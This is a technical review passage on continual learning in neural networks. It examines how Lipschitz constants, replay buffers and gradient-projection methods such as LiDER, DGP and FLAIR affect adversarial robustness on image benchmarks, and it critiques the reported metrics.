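A network that has learned 30 tasks of equal length has also trained 30 times as long as a network that has learned one. Lewandowski and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Merrill and colleagues that, in large-scale training without a sequence of tasks, the overall size of the weights grows in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps. If each layer's largest singular value grew at that rate, training 30 times as long would multiply it by √30 ≈ 5.5. The product bound for a ten-layer network would grow as t⁵, so doubling the training time would multiply the bound by 32 without any new task.

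This, like the slow rise in Luo's model, is a reason to compare the Lipschitz constant's growth over a task sequence with its growth over equally long training on one task.

Dohare and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to such a comparison. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk forwards using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In one version the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, and in another it stayed constant for 50 million. With constant friction, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. The network's weights still grew steadily, even though it was given no new tasks and was losing the one skill it had. The comparison isn't perfect, because the robot's training data change whenever its behaviour does, even if the friction stays constant.

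The image experiments also suggest that new capabilities are not the cause of the growth in L. The lower bounds on L rise when a network has to fit more examples at once, but neither permuted MNIST nor the random-label tasks require this. Each new task replaces the previous one, and the network has no replay buffer. The random-label tasks give the same image a new label each time, so a network that isn't told which task it is doing couldn't fit the old and new tasks together, whatever its capacity. The theoretical minimum for L is therefore no higher after the thirtieth task than after the first.

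The growth could still come from longer training or from the task switches themselves, since a network starts each new task with large errors and has to change its weights a lot. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 48 million permuted digits and changed the permutation after every 10,000, 100,000 or 1 million examples, which gives 4,800, 480 or 48 tasks for the same amount of training. Accuracy on new tasks fell over time at all three rates, but they report only accuracies for this comparison. Plotting the largest singular values for the same runs would separate the two causes by showing whether the values depend on the number of tasks or only on the amount of training.

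In another of their experiments, the training data accumulated. An 18-layer network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time while still training on all the earlier classes, so its training set grew from 2,250 images to 45,000. If the network fits the label noise in all of them, the law of robustness implies that the minimum L rises by a factor of √20 ≈ 4.5. For this experiment, they plotted accuracy, inactive units and the diversity of the units' outputs, but not the size of the weights. By the end, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes.

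In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) also let the data accumulate, in one test adding 10% of a dataset's images at each of ten stages. Their method, FIRE, resets the network between stages. It replaces each treated weight matrix with approximately the nearest matrix whose singular values are all equal, then rescales it by a fixed factor. This removes any excess growth in the largest singular value. Accuracy dropped slightly or not noticeably after these resets. The gains over ordinary training were largest for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for VGG-16, another convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet. For a small transformer on CIFAR-100, FIRE did about as well as the best alternatives.

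These results suggest that networks don't need the accumulated growth to keep what they have learned or to learn more, but they don't show how much growth there was. To compare reset methods, Han and colleagues used the deviation from isometry, which is the sum of (σ² − 1)² over a matrix's singular values σ. This deviation limits the largest singular value, but it also rises when singular values fall below 1. For example, a matrix with one singular value of √3 and the rest equal to 1 has a deviation of 4. A matrix with four singular values of zero and the rest equal to 1 has the same deviation, although its largest singular value is only 1. They compared the methods after a reset and did not test any of the networks with adversarial attacks.

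Lewandowski and colleagues got a similar result by limiting the singular values during training. For each layer, they added a penalty of (σ₁² − 1)², where σ₁ is the largest singular value, and a smaller term for the biases. The penalised networks kept their ability to fit new labels, while the unpenalised networks, whose singular values grew, gradually lost it. This suggests that learning more tasks does not require the growth, since preventing it made later tasks easier to learn.

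### The replay experiment

Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, tested the link more directly by comparing both an estimate of L and accuracy under attack in networks that learn with a replay buffer. They expected that a network with a small buffer would see the same few old images so often that it would overfit them and forget the rest of the old data. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, each training step used 64 new images and 64 stored ones, and each task lasted for 50 passes through the new data. An image in a buffer of 500 therefore comes up about 500 times during each later task, compared with 125 times in a buffer of 2,000.

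To look for this, they plotted the margin around images from the first of five two-class CIFAR-10 tasks. Each plot was a grid centered on an image, with one axis in a random direction and the other in the direction of the first step of a simple gradient attack. The points with a positive margin form the region where the network's answer is still correct. They repeated this after each of the five tasks. The region tightened around the stored images and eroded around first-task images that were not stored.

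Forgetting could explain the smaller regions around images outside the buffer, because their margins would fall even if L stayed the same. The stored images are more informative because the network keeps training on them, so their margins should stay fairly large. A large margin inside a small region means the scores change quickly nearby, which is consistent with a larger local Lipschitz constant. However, the number of classes also grows from two to ten, and if the plots include all of them, the new classes could shrink the region without making the old scores any steeper.

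The plots cover only a few examples and two of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. A much smaller change in some other direction could cause a misclassification, so the plots can't prove that the network's answer stays correct within a given radius.

A second experiment, by Bonicelli and colleagues, avoids the problem of new rivals by counting only classes from each image's own task. They took a network that had finished all its CIFAR-100 tasks and tried to identify which first-task images had been in its buffer. For each image, they averaged the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and its closest rival over many random perturbations. They could recognise the stored images from this average, and more reliably when the buffer was smaller. This confirms that networks behave differently around stored images, but it doesn't show that they are steeper there,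 because a high average could reflect a higher margin at the image itself.

### Smaller buffers and larger estimates of L

The direct comparison between L and robustness is across buffer sizes. Networks with smaller buffers had larger estimated Lipschitz constants and lower accuracy under attack. This is what we would expect if a larger L made networks easier to fool, but the comparison doesn't vary the number of tasks learned. Smaller buffers also cause more forgetting, which is a serious confounder.

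Their clean accuracies on CIFAR-100 show how large that effect is. DER++, a replay method that stores the network's earlier scores along with the images, reached 52.08% with 2,000 stored images but only 37.13% with 500. Robust accuracy with the smaller buffer would therefore be at most 37.13%, regardless of L. Separating the two effects would require attacking only old images that both networks classify correctly.

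It is still interesting that L was smaller with the larger buffer, because the law of robustness might suggest the opposite. A network with a larger buffer has more old examples to fit, and the networks with larger buffers did retain more. With DER++, forgetting on CIFAR-100 fell from 49.80 points to 31.10 when the buffer grew from 500 to 2,000. If fitting more examples drove L up, the networks with larger buffers should have had a larger L.

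The law gives only a minimum for L, so this result doesn't contradict it. Suppose the network fits 5,000 new images and everything in its buffer. Increasing the buffer from 500 to 2,000 images then raises the minimum by a factor of √(7,000/5,500) ≈ 1.13, and repeating a few images hundreds of times could easily have a larger effect. Still, the result suggests that, at this scale, L depends more on how the network rehearses old tasks than on how many examples it must fit.

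### How the estimate and the penalty work

All of this depends on how well Bonicelli and colleagues estimate L. They start from the product bound, but computing the largest singular value of a whole block of convolutional layers is expensive, so they use a substitute. They run a batch of images through the network and record the outputs of two consecutive layers as matrices, with one row per image. After scaling these outputs to a standard length, they multiply the two matrices together to get

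M = (outputs of layer k)ᵀ · (outputs of layer k − 1).

The largest eigenvalue λ of MᵀM then serves as a proxy for the square of the layer's largest singular value. Power iteration finds λ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by MᵀM until the vector's direction settles.

The scaling step makes it hard to interpret λ as a Lipschitz constant. If a layer starts to amplify its input twice as much, its true constant doubles, but the scaling removes the difference and λ stays the same. Instead, λ depends on how similar the layers' outputs are for different images. Suppose a batch has two images and each layer's output for each image is scaled to length 1. If the two images produce identical outputs, λ is 4. If their outputs are perpendicular in both layers, λ is 1, however strongly the layer amplifies its input.

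Bonicelli and colleagues call their estimate coarse and note that tighter methods exist but require more computation. If they also used this estimate to compare buffer sizes, the larger values for small buffers may partly reflect stored images whose representations in the network have become more similar.

Their training method, LiDER, adds two penalties based on λ, which it computes only from the stored images. Averaged over the layers, the penalties are

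α · |λ − c| + β · λ,

where c is a target for each layer and α and β set the strengths. The network learns the targets along with its weights. With the first term alone, it could escape the penalty by moving each target to the current value of λ, so the second term pushes λ itself towards zero. When λ is above its target, both terms push it down. When it is below, the first term pushes it up with strength α and the second pushes it down with strength β. This fits the finding that, for networks trained from scratch, the method worked best when the two strengths were similar and β was at least as large as α. A much larger β made the network too smooth to fit the data.

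### Accuracy under the penalty

Bonicelli and colleagues found that penalising L raised a network's average accuracy over many tasks, which suggests that the network doesn't need a large L to hold them. They added LiDER to five replay methods on three datasets, with different buffer sizes and with or without pre-training, and final clean accuracy rose in all 40 combinations. The average gain was 2.32 points on CIFAR-100, 2.08 on miniImageNet (100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks) and 4.36 on CUB-200 (200 bird species in ten tasks).

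One of the largest gains from adding LiDER was for DER++ on CUB-200 with 400 stored images, where accuracy rose from 49.30% to 57.90% and forgetting fell from 36.05 to 27.55 points. In plots of the margin around stored first-task images, the region of correct answers also shrank much less over the five CIFAR-10 tasks when ER-ACE, another replay method, used LiDER.

This is good evidence against a simple trade-off between smoothness and the number of tasks a network can hold. It is weaker evidence that lowering L was what helped, partly because λ is such an indirect measure. Keeping the stored images distinct inside the network could improve accuracy by itself. Bonicelli and colleagues also tried applying the penalty to the current task's images instead of the stored ones. The final accuracies for DER++ were:

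| Images under the penalty | CIFAR-100, 500 stored images, no pre-training | CUB-200, 400 stored images, pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.13% | 49.30% |
| Stored images | 39.25% | 57.90% |
| Current task's images | 34.78% | 56.96% |

On CUB-200, penalising the current task's images gave 7.66 points of the 8.60-point gain. These are not the images that the network repeats from the buffer, so most of the gain probably has little to do with overfitting the buffer. Bonicelli and colleagues chose this dataset because its training set is small and good results depend on preserving what the network learned in pre-training, so the penalty may help mainly by protecting the pre-trained weights.

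On CIFAR-100, where the network was trained from scratch, applying the penalty to the current task's images lowered accuracy by 2.35 points. Stricter control of the stored images could also lower accuracy. When Bonicelli and colleagues fixed the targets in advance instead of letting the network learn them, DER++ with 500 stored images reached 36.42%, slightly below its accuracy with no penalty.

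## Defended networks that go on to learn other tasks

The networks in the replay experiment had no defence against attacks, so they had little robustness to lose. In *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network to resist small changes to its input, had it learn nine more tasks, and then attacked it on all ten. With some training methods, the network kept nearly all its clean accuracy on the old tasks but lost most of its robustness.

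They also proposed Double Gradient Projection (DGP), which largely prevents this loss. For old inputs, DGP tries to preserve both the network's scores, which determine the margin, and how steeply those scores change with the input. This makes it a useful test of whether old inputs become easier to attack because the scores become steeper.

### A penalty on the input gradient

The defence comes from Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. In the form that Ru and colleagues used, training minimises

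H + λ · ‖∇ₓH‖,

where H is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The input gradient ∇ₓH lists how fast the loss changes with each pixel. If it is small, a slight change to a training image barely changes the loss. Ru and colleagues applied the penalty on every task, with λ = 50 for handwritten digits and λ = 1 for photographs.

This is similar to limiting the local Lipschitz constant, but the network can reduce the penalty without becoming more robust. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. If that probability is 10%, doubling every score doubles the gradient of the score difference but cuts the probability to about 1.2%. The gradient of the loss therefore falls by a factor of about four, even though the same attacks still fool the network.

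Ross and Doshi-Velez found that networks trained with the penalty resist adversarial examples made to fool other networks but "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", in which the attacker can use the network's own gradients. The robustness tested in these experiments is therefore fairly modest to begin with.

### Keeping old scores fixed

DGP builds on a method against forgetting, GPM, which Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) introduced in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*. GPM relies on a simple fact about layers. Let X hold a layer's inputs for the old images, one row per image, and let W be the layer's weights, so that the layer computes XW before its nonlinearity. If a new task changes the weights by ΔW, the layer computes X(W + ΔW) = XW + XΔW. So if

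XΔW = 0,

the layer's output for the old images stays exactly the same. The next layer then receives the same inputs as before, and if its own weight change meets the same condition, its output stays the same too. Applied to every layer, the condition preserves the network's final scores on the old images.

In practice, the old inputs usually extend at least slightly in every direction, so only ΔW = 0 would satisfy the condition exactly. GPM therefore protects only the main directions. It finds them by singular value decomposition (SVD), which gives perpendicular directions for the rows of X, ordered by how much of the data lies along each. GPM keeps the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the data's total squared size. Ru and colleagues set this share at 95% or 99% for the digit networks, depending on the layer.

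During later tasks, GPM removes the part of each weight update that lies along any stored direction. It stores only these directions, not old images.

### Keeping old slopes fixed

An update can preserve a network's scores on old images but change how sensitive those scores are to the pixels. Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights (1, 1), and an old image gives it the inputs (2, 1), so its output is 3. Learning a new task changes the weights by (1, −2). The output for the old image changes by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so GPM would allow this update. But the weight on the first input has gone from 1 to 2. If brightening some pixel raises only that input, the output now changes twice as fast with that pixel, and an attacker can get the same effect by changing the pixel half as much.

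DGP therefore adds a second condition, GΔW = 0, where G is the matrix of gradients of the layer's inputs with respect to the pixels of the old images. By the chain rule, the gradients of the layer's outputs are GW, with the entries for inactive ReLU units set to 0. The second condition keeps GW unchanged, since G(W + ΔW) = GW, and the first keeps the same units active. Together they preserve the gradients at every layer, including those of the final scores.

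The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train the network on a task with the penalty on input gradients.
2. Run a sample of the task's images through the network, collect each layer's inputs, and store their main directions.
3. Collect the gradients of those inputs with respect to the images, and store their main directions too.
4. On later tasks, remove the part of each weight update that lies along any direction in either set.

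In the example, the pixel's gradient points along (1, 0), so the second condition rules out the update (1, −2) and every other update that the first condition allowed. This happens because there are only two dimensions and each condition removes one. Real layers have hundreds of dimensions, but the conditions can gradually remove those too as tasks accumulate.

Even the exact version doesn't guarantee robustness, because it preserves the scores and gradients only at the sampled old images, and an attack moves away from them. New weights could leave a network unchanged at an image but make it much steeper a short distance away, where different units switch on. The conditions therefore don't limit the local Lipschitz constant over a neighbourhood and can't certify a radius.

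### The cheaper version and the separate first layers

The exact gradient matrix is very large, with 235,200 rows for 300 images of digits at 784 pixels each. Ru and colleagues instead sum the gradients over all the pixels of an image, which leaves one row per image. This protects how fast each score changes when every pixel brightens by the same amount.

This is a much weaker guarantee because an attacker can brighten some pixels and darken others. If a score has gradients of +1 and −1 for two pixels, their sum is 0. If learning a new task changes them to +100 and −100, the sum is still 0, but an ℓ∞ attack on those two pixels can move the score 100 times as far.

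Ru and colleagues checked whether the less demanding version still stabilises the gradients by comparing the gradients for first-task images before and after each later task. With DGP, their similarity fell fairly slowly. Similarity was measured as the cosine of the angle between the old and new gradients, which ignores length and would stay at 1 even if every gradient doubled. The result therefore shows that the gradients kept roughly the same direction, but doesn't show whether they stayed small.

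For the first layer, the exact condition becomes ΔW = 0, meaning the weights can't change, because the layer's inputs are the pixels and the gradient of the pixels with respect to themselves is the identity matrix. Ru and colleagues found that freezing the first layer after the first task seriously reduced the network's ability to learn later ones, so they gave each task its own first layer and did the same for every method they compared.

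This makes the experiments a rather mild test of continual learning. The setting is task-incremental, because the model needs the task label to pick the right first layer. The tasks also share few weights. The digit network has layers of 256, 256 and 10 units, with 200,704 weights for each task and only 68,096 shared by all tasks. After ten tasks, about 97% of the weights are each used by only one task. The number of weights has then grown by a factor of 7.7 and the number of training images by a factor of 10, so the minimum L in the law of robustness rises by only about 14%, compared with 216% for a network of fixed size.

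### Robustness lost without forgetting

Rotated MNIST consists of ten tasks, each with the same handwritten digits turned by a different angle. Ru and colleagues report average accuracy over all ten tasks at the end of training, along with backward transfer. A low final figure shows a loss of robustness only if the network was more robust when it first learned the tasks. That starting point can be calculated as

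average when first learned = final average − 0.9 × backward transfer.

The factor is 0.9 because only nine of the ten tasks are followed by another task. For example, GEM, a replay method, ended with 11.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and a backward transfer of −73 points, so its accuracy just after learning each task averaged 11.9 + 0.9 × 73 = 77.6%. The starting figures in the table are rounded to whole numbers because the published backward transfer values are rounded.

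| Method, with the gradient penalty | Clean, when first learned | Clean, at the end | AutoAttack, when first learned | AutoAttack, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 96% | 32.3% | 83% | 14.1% |
| EWC | 97% | 80.7% | 83% | 45.1% |
| GEM | 98% | 96.7% | 78% | 11.9% |
| GPM | 98% | 97.1% | 78% | 68.8% |
| DGP | 98% | 98.1% | 80% | 81.6% |

All five methods started with similar robustness. Without protection against forgetting, the network lost most of what it had learned, so its robust accuracy inevitably collapsed. EWC, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, also lost a fair amount of clean accuracy.

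GEM is the most informative case because it hardly forgot anything. Its clean accuracy fell by only about 1 point, but its accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 66 points. The final 11.9% slightly overstates how robust it remained on earlier tasks, because it includes the last task, which the network had just learned. If that task was about as robust as the others had been when first learned, the average for the nine earlier tasks was about 5%. The results were nearly the same on Permuted MNIST, where GEM ended with 96.4% clean accuracy and 12.1% under AutoAttack.

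The way GEM works makes this less surprising. It stores some examples from each task and checks whether each weight update would increase the loss on them (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017, *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*). If so, it replaces the update with the nearest one that wouldn't. This protects the network's answers on the stored examples but doesn't limit how quickly those answers change for nearby inputs. In the example with two inputs, GEM would allow the update (1, −2), just as GPM would.

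GPM kept more robustness but still lost about 9 points under AutoAttack, compared with 1 point of clean accuracy. GPM holds the old scores roughly fixed, so smaller margins probably don't explain much of this loss. DGP also protects the gradients, and it lost no robustness. This is some of the better evidence that steeper scores around the old images make attacks easier.

The comparison between DGP and GPM isn't conclusive, because DGP also protects more directions and so restricts the weights more overall. Raising GPM's thresholds until it protects as many directions as DGP would show whether it matters that the extra directions come from gradients. It would also help to measure the margin and L before and after each task, since the gradient similarities can't replace those measurements.

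### Photographs

The results on CIFAR-100, again in ten tasks, were weaker. GEM and DGP ended with almost the same clean accuracy, 47.7% and 48.0%, and both had a backward transfer of −13 points. Under AutoAttack, however, GEM ended with 21.2% and DGP with 36.6%, although GEM's average had been slightly higher when the tasks were first learned (about 51%, compared with 47%). The two methods forgot equally, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the difference in robustness.

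DGP's average accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about 11 points here, but its clean accuracy fell by about 12, so forgetting alone could account for the lost robustness.

GPM ended with 53.7% clean accuracy, higher than DGP's, and 34.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly lower than DGP's. Ru and colleagues suggest that DGP's clean accuracy was lower because its extra protected directions left less room to learn. That seems to explain only about half of the gap. DGP was already about 3 points behind GPM when the tasks were first learned, which fits their explanation. The other 2.7 points came from DGP forgetting more, which is odd for a method that protects more directions. DGP may forget more because it compresses its store of directions when the store is full, which removes some of the protection.

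The CIFAR-100 figures for FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, look wrong and can't be used to measure robustness. Every method scored higher under the attack than on unaltered images. DGP, for example, scored 67.2% under FGSM and 48.0% with no attack.

### Why PGD missed the loss

On Rotated MNIST, GEM's final accuracy was 76.5% under PGD but 11.9% under AutoAttack. Tested with PGD alone, GEM would have appeared to lose about 7 points of robustness instead of 66.

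The disagreement is even larger than it looks, because Ru and colleagues let PGD change each pixel by up to 40/255 but limited AutoAttack to 20/255. Every adversarial example AutoAttack found was therefore also within PGD's limit. GEM's true robust accuracy at 40/255 can be at most 11.9%, so PGD's estimate was at least 64 points too high.

Croce and Hein (2020), who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give two reasons why PGD can fail like this. One is its fixed step size. The other is the same loophole as in the gradient penalty. If the network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct class is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the loss vanishes, and PGD has no direction to follow. They demonstrated this on a supposedly robust CIFAR-10 network. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD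 far more successful, even though this doesn't change any of the network's answers.

AutoAttack is less exposed to the problem because one of its PGD variants uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores grow by the same factor, and another of its attacks doesn't use gradients. In Croce and Hein's tests on more than 50 published defences, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points.

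Inflated scores may plausibly explain GEM's result, since GEM allows the loss on old examples to keep falling and larger scores are an easy way to lower it. Ru and colleagues could test this by dividing the network's scores by a constant and running PGD again. But inflated scores would explain only why PGD missed the drop in robustness, not what caused it.

A similar problem affects the other defence they tried, distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's output probabilities. Ru and colleagues found that the distilled network's robustness also faded as it learned more tasks. But Ross and Doshi-Velez had found that distilled networks were generally no more robust than undefended ones, and that attacks often failed on them only because the gradients vanished. The distilled network may therefore only have appeared robust before it learned the later tasks.

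### Small attacks and limited room

The attacks were also smaller than usual. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack could change each pixel by at most 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. On digits, the limit was 20/255, or about 0.078, while Ross and Doshi-Velez used 0.3 for adversarial training.

Ru and colleagues say they reduced the attack sizes because, with stronger attacks, robustness dropped sharply after only two or three new tasks with every method, including DGP. Their results show that a network trained with DGP can learn nine more tasks without becoming easier to fool with very small perturbations. Nobody has shown this for DGP with perturbations of ordinary size, and the early trials suggest that it fails there. One likely reason is that DGP controls the slope only at the old images themselves, and this control helps less the further an attack can move from them. *Repurposing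 Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites the loss of robustness that Ru and colleagues found as a motivation for work on language models, but the evidence so far comes from small image classifiers.

DGP also limits how much a network can go on learning. A layer with 256 inputs has only 256 perpendicular directions to protect, and DGP adds two sets of protected directions after every task. Once all 256 are protected, the shared layers can keep learning only if DGP gives up some protection, so Ru and colleagues kept only the most important directions. DGP also needs about twice the memory and computing time of GPM. These limits were manageable for the digit networks, which had ten tasks and mostly separate weights, but might not be for a network that has to learn hundreds of tasks.

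### New tasks as attacks on the weights

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes forgetting as a kind of adversarial attack. The researchers found that training on a new task tends to change the weights in the directions that most harm performance on the old one. Unlike an adversarial example, which changes the input, the attack in this analogy changes the weights.

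A network's sensitivity to changes in its input can be quite different from its sensitivity to changes in its weights. For the function f = w · x, the slope is w with respect to the input and x with respect to the weights, so larger weights steepen the first slope without affecting the second. A network that forgets easily is therefore not necessarily easy to fool.

Peng and colleagues measured the curvature of the old task's loss, which is how quickly the loss steepens as the weights move in a given direction. Very few directions have high curvature. If training on a new task moved the weights at random, about 0.06% of the squared length of the update would fall on the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature. In their experiments, nearly 10% did. The effect appeared even when the first task was to classify images and the second was to judge the sentiment of sentences, so similarity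 between the two tasks' data can't be the whole explanation.

For a well-trained old task, the damage is approximately

increase in old loss ≈ ½ · α · ‖Δθ‖² · c,

where Δθ is the change in all the weights and c is the average curvature over all directions. The factor α is 1 for a random change, and values far above 1 mean that the update is concentrated on sensitive directions. Without any protection against forgetting, α was around 1,000.

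Peng and colleagues argue that training on the old task leaves weight matrices that pass on a few directions strongly and almost block the rest. The old task's sensitive directions and the new task's updates both depend on products of these matrices, so they fall along the same few directions. They proved a version of this for networks without nonlinearities, and only for the first step of training on a new task. The effect requires at least two layers.

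The analysis also suggests a weakness in DGP. Gradient projection methods such as GPM reduced α to around 100, but not to 1. They remove the overlap that comes from the layers before a given layer, but not the overlap from the layers after it. Peng and colleagues' method, backGP, adds a projection for the later layers. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, adding it to a version of GPM raised final clean accuracy from 77.56% to 89.75% and changed backward transfer from −14.89 points to −0.35. DGP projects its updates on the same side as GPM, so it probably misses the same overlap, and a projection like backGP's might help it keep old scores and gradients fixed. However, Peng and colleagues were studying forgetting, and their results are for clean accuracy.

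That version of GPM also penalized each layer's deviation from isometry, which Han and colleagues used to compare resets. The penalty pushes every singular value towards 1. By itself, it raised GPM's final clean accuracy by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, by 7.6 points with 20 tasks, and by 3.8 points on Tiny ImageNet with 25 tasks. It helped the network learn new tasks, as in the experiments of Lewandowski and colleagues, and here it also reduced forgetting.

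## Adversarial training when classes arrive in stages

Ru and colleagues used a weak defence, small attacks and a separate first layer for each task. In *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) ran a harder, class-incremental test. They taught a ResNet-18 the CIFAR-10 classes in five stages of two, or the CIFAR-100 classes in ten stages of ten. At every stage they used the standard defence, training the network on images attacked with PGD. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, four times the limit that Ru and colleagues set for AutoAttack on CIFAR-100.

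With plain adversarial training and no stored images, the network had 18.98% clean accuracy and 16.30% accuracy under PGD after the last stage of CIFAR-10. Ordinary forgetting explains most of this loss, but adversarial training makes the forgetting worse.

### How attacks on new images lower old scores

Suppose the network learned to recognize cats in an earlier stage and is now learning to recognize ships. The usual loss turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and its gradient with respect to a wrong class's score is that class's probability. If the network gives an unaltered image of a ship a 5% chance of being a cat, training pushes the cat score down with a gradient of 0.05.

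An attack on a ship image raises the score of some other class. Early in a stage this is often an old class, because the network hasn't learned the new ones well yet. If the network gives the attacked ship a 40% probability of being a cat, training pushes the cat score down with a strength of 0.40, eight times the push at a 5% probability. Without stored cat images in the training data, nothing pushes the score back up, and eventually the cat scores of real cats fall too. Their margins become negative, so the network forgets them whether or not its Lipschitz constant has changed.

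*Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) derives this effect and measures the extra forgetting. With simple replay on CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased forgetting on unaltered images from 60.00 to 80.58 points when the buffer held 200 images, and from 15.35 to 37.72 points when it held 5,120. Attacked images also produced larger gradients at the output layer than unaltered ones, but this is weaker evidence for the effect because the total gradient includes the stronger push on the correct class.

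Distillation, a common remedy for forgetting, runs into the same conflict. The network from the previous stage acts as a teacher, and training penalises the new network if its scores for old classes depart from the teacher's. When an attack makes a ship look like a cat, this penalty favours keeping the cat score near the teacher's, while the ordinary loss pushes it down. Cho and colleagues tried three distillation methods without stored images, and the accuracy of all three on CIFAR-10 was within half a point of plain adversarial training, with and without an attack.

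### A ratio that rewards forgetting

Cho and colleagues tracked lost robustness with robust backward transfer, which is backward transfer calculated from accuracy under PGD instead of clean accuracy. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results without stored images, along with the ratio of robust to clean accuracy. R-LwF-MC is an existing distillation method that they adapted to adversarial training, and FLAIR is their own.

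| Method | Clean | PGD | PGD ÷ clean | Robust backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 18.98% | 16.30% | 0.86 | −72.36 |
| R-LwF-MC | 40.24% | 15.85% | 0.39 | −34.05 |
| FLAIR | 43.64% | 18.42% | 0.42 | −22.09 |

The network that forgot the most is about twice as robust as the other two when judged by the ratio. The last stage of CIFAR-10 contains ships and trucks, which make up 20% of the test images. A network that classified 95% of them correctly and everything else wrongly would have 19% clean accuracy, almost exactly the same as plain adversarial training. An attacker trying to get this network to misclassify a ship effectively has only one other class to aim for, and the network has just finished training on attacked ships and trucks. The other two networks still recognise some older classes, so an attack has more ways to succeed.

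The ratio of robust to clean accuracy also depends on how many classes the network chooses among, even if the network stays the same. Mi and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on all ten classes at once. Its accuracy was 79.33% on clean images and 50.93% under PGD when it chose among all ten, a ratio of 0.64. When they restricted its choice to a pair of classes that included the correct one, its accuracies were 94.80% and 74.63%, and the ratio rose to 0.79.

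Robust backward transfer has a different weakness, because a method can score well by having less robustness to lose. The calculation used for Rotated MNIST, with a factor of 0.8 for five tasks, shows that PGD accuracy on each task when it was first learned averaged 74.2% for plain adversarial training and 36.1% for FLAIR. FLAIR's transfer is 50 points better, but its final network was only about 2 points more robust.

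The low starting figure is only partly a flaw in FLAIR. Each new pair of classes is easier to defend if the network has forgotten the earlier ones, because it no longer has to distinguish, for example, attacked ships from cats. Cho and colleagues don't report the fairer comparison, which would use only the old images that the network classified correctly both times.

### The three parts of FLAIR

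The first part of FLAIR removes the conflict over old scores. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision and applies the labels of new images only to the decisions about new classes. For the old classes, it trains the network to match the previous network's outputs on the same attacked images. Training on an attacked ship therefore no longer pushes the cat score towards zero. But if the previous network gave the attacked ship a high cat score, the new network learns to do the same, and that score competes with the ship score. This may be one reason FLAIR's starting robustness is low.

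The second part tries to preserve how the network responds to an attack. For an attack δ on an image x, the change in a score is approximately

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. FLAIR penalises differences between the old and new networks' values of f(x + δ) − f(x). If an attack raised the old network's cat score by 0.3, it should raise the new network's by about 0.3 as well. This is much cheaper than computing gradients and Hessians, but it constrains only one direction for each image, and within that direction a change in the first term can cancel a change in the second. Without stored images, FLAIR also applies the penalty only to images of new classes. It can preserve how steep the cat score is around ships, but it never checks the score around cats.

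The third part is stronger data augmentation, or random changes to the training images that add variety. Cho and colleagues use it only in a version called FLAIR+. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and each stage supplies only a fraction of it.

They also tested combinations of these parts on CIFAR-10 without stored images. With the first part alone, the network had 40.24% clean accuracy and 15.84% under AutoAttack. Adding the second part, which preserves the response to attacks, raised these to 43.64% and 17.02%, so the ratio of AutoAttack accuracy to clean accuracy stayed at 0.39. The ratio is a fairer guide here because the two networks forgot similar amounts, and the second part seems to have mainly reduced forgetting. Augmentation then raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 20.46% while clean accuracy barely changed, so it accounts for most of the gain in robustness itself.

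### Changes in gradients and curvature

Adversarially trained networks tend to have a flat loss surface around each image, meaning that the loss changes slowly and evenly as the pixels change. Cho and colleagues argue that learning new tasks destroys this flatness around old images. Their first measure, gradient forgetting, is the average of

‖∇f_T(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖₂

over the test images x of every earlier task i, where f_i is the network just after task i and f_T is the final network. Hessian forgetting is the same average for the Hessian. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training had a gradient forgetting of 1.64 and a Hessian forgetting of 2.18. FLAIR had 0.96 and 1.14 without its second part, and 0.58 and 0.67 with it.

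Both measures are related to the local Lipschitz constant, which for a single score is the largest gradient length in the neighbourhood. If the gradient at the image has length g and the Hessian's largest stretch within distance ρ is h, the local constant within that distance is at most g + hρ. For example, if g = 1, h = 4 and ρ = 0.5, it is at most 3.

However, gradient forgetting measures how much the gradient changed, not its length. If the gradient's direction stays the same, gradient forgetting is 1.5 whether its length shrinks from 2 to 0.5 or grows from 0.5 to 2. If a gradient turns by 90 degrees and its length stays at 1, gradient forgetting is 1.41, although the slope is no steeper. A high value may therefore mean only that the network has forgotten the image and now responds to it differently.

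A low gradient forgetting value is more informative than a high one, because the average gradient length can't have grown by more than that value. For FLAIR on CIFAR-10, the growth was at most 0.58. Without the lengths, it's impossible to tell whether this is a small fraction of the original length. Neither measure takes the margin into account.

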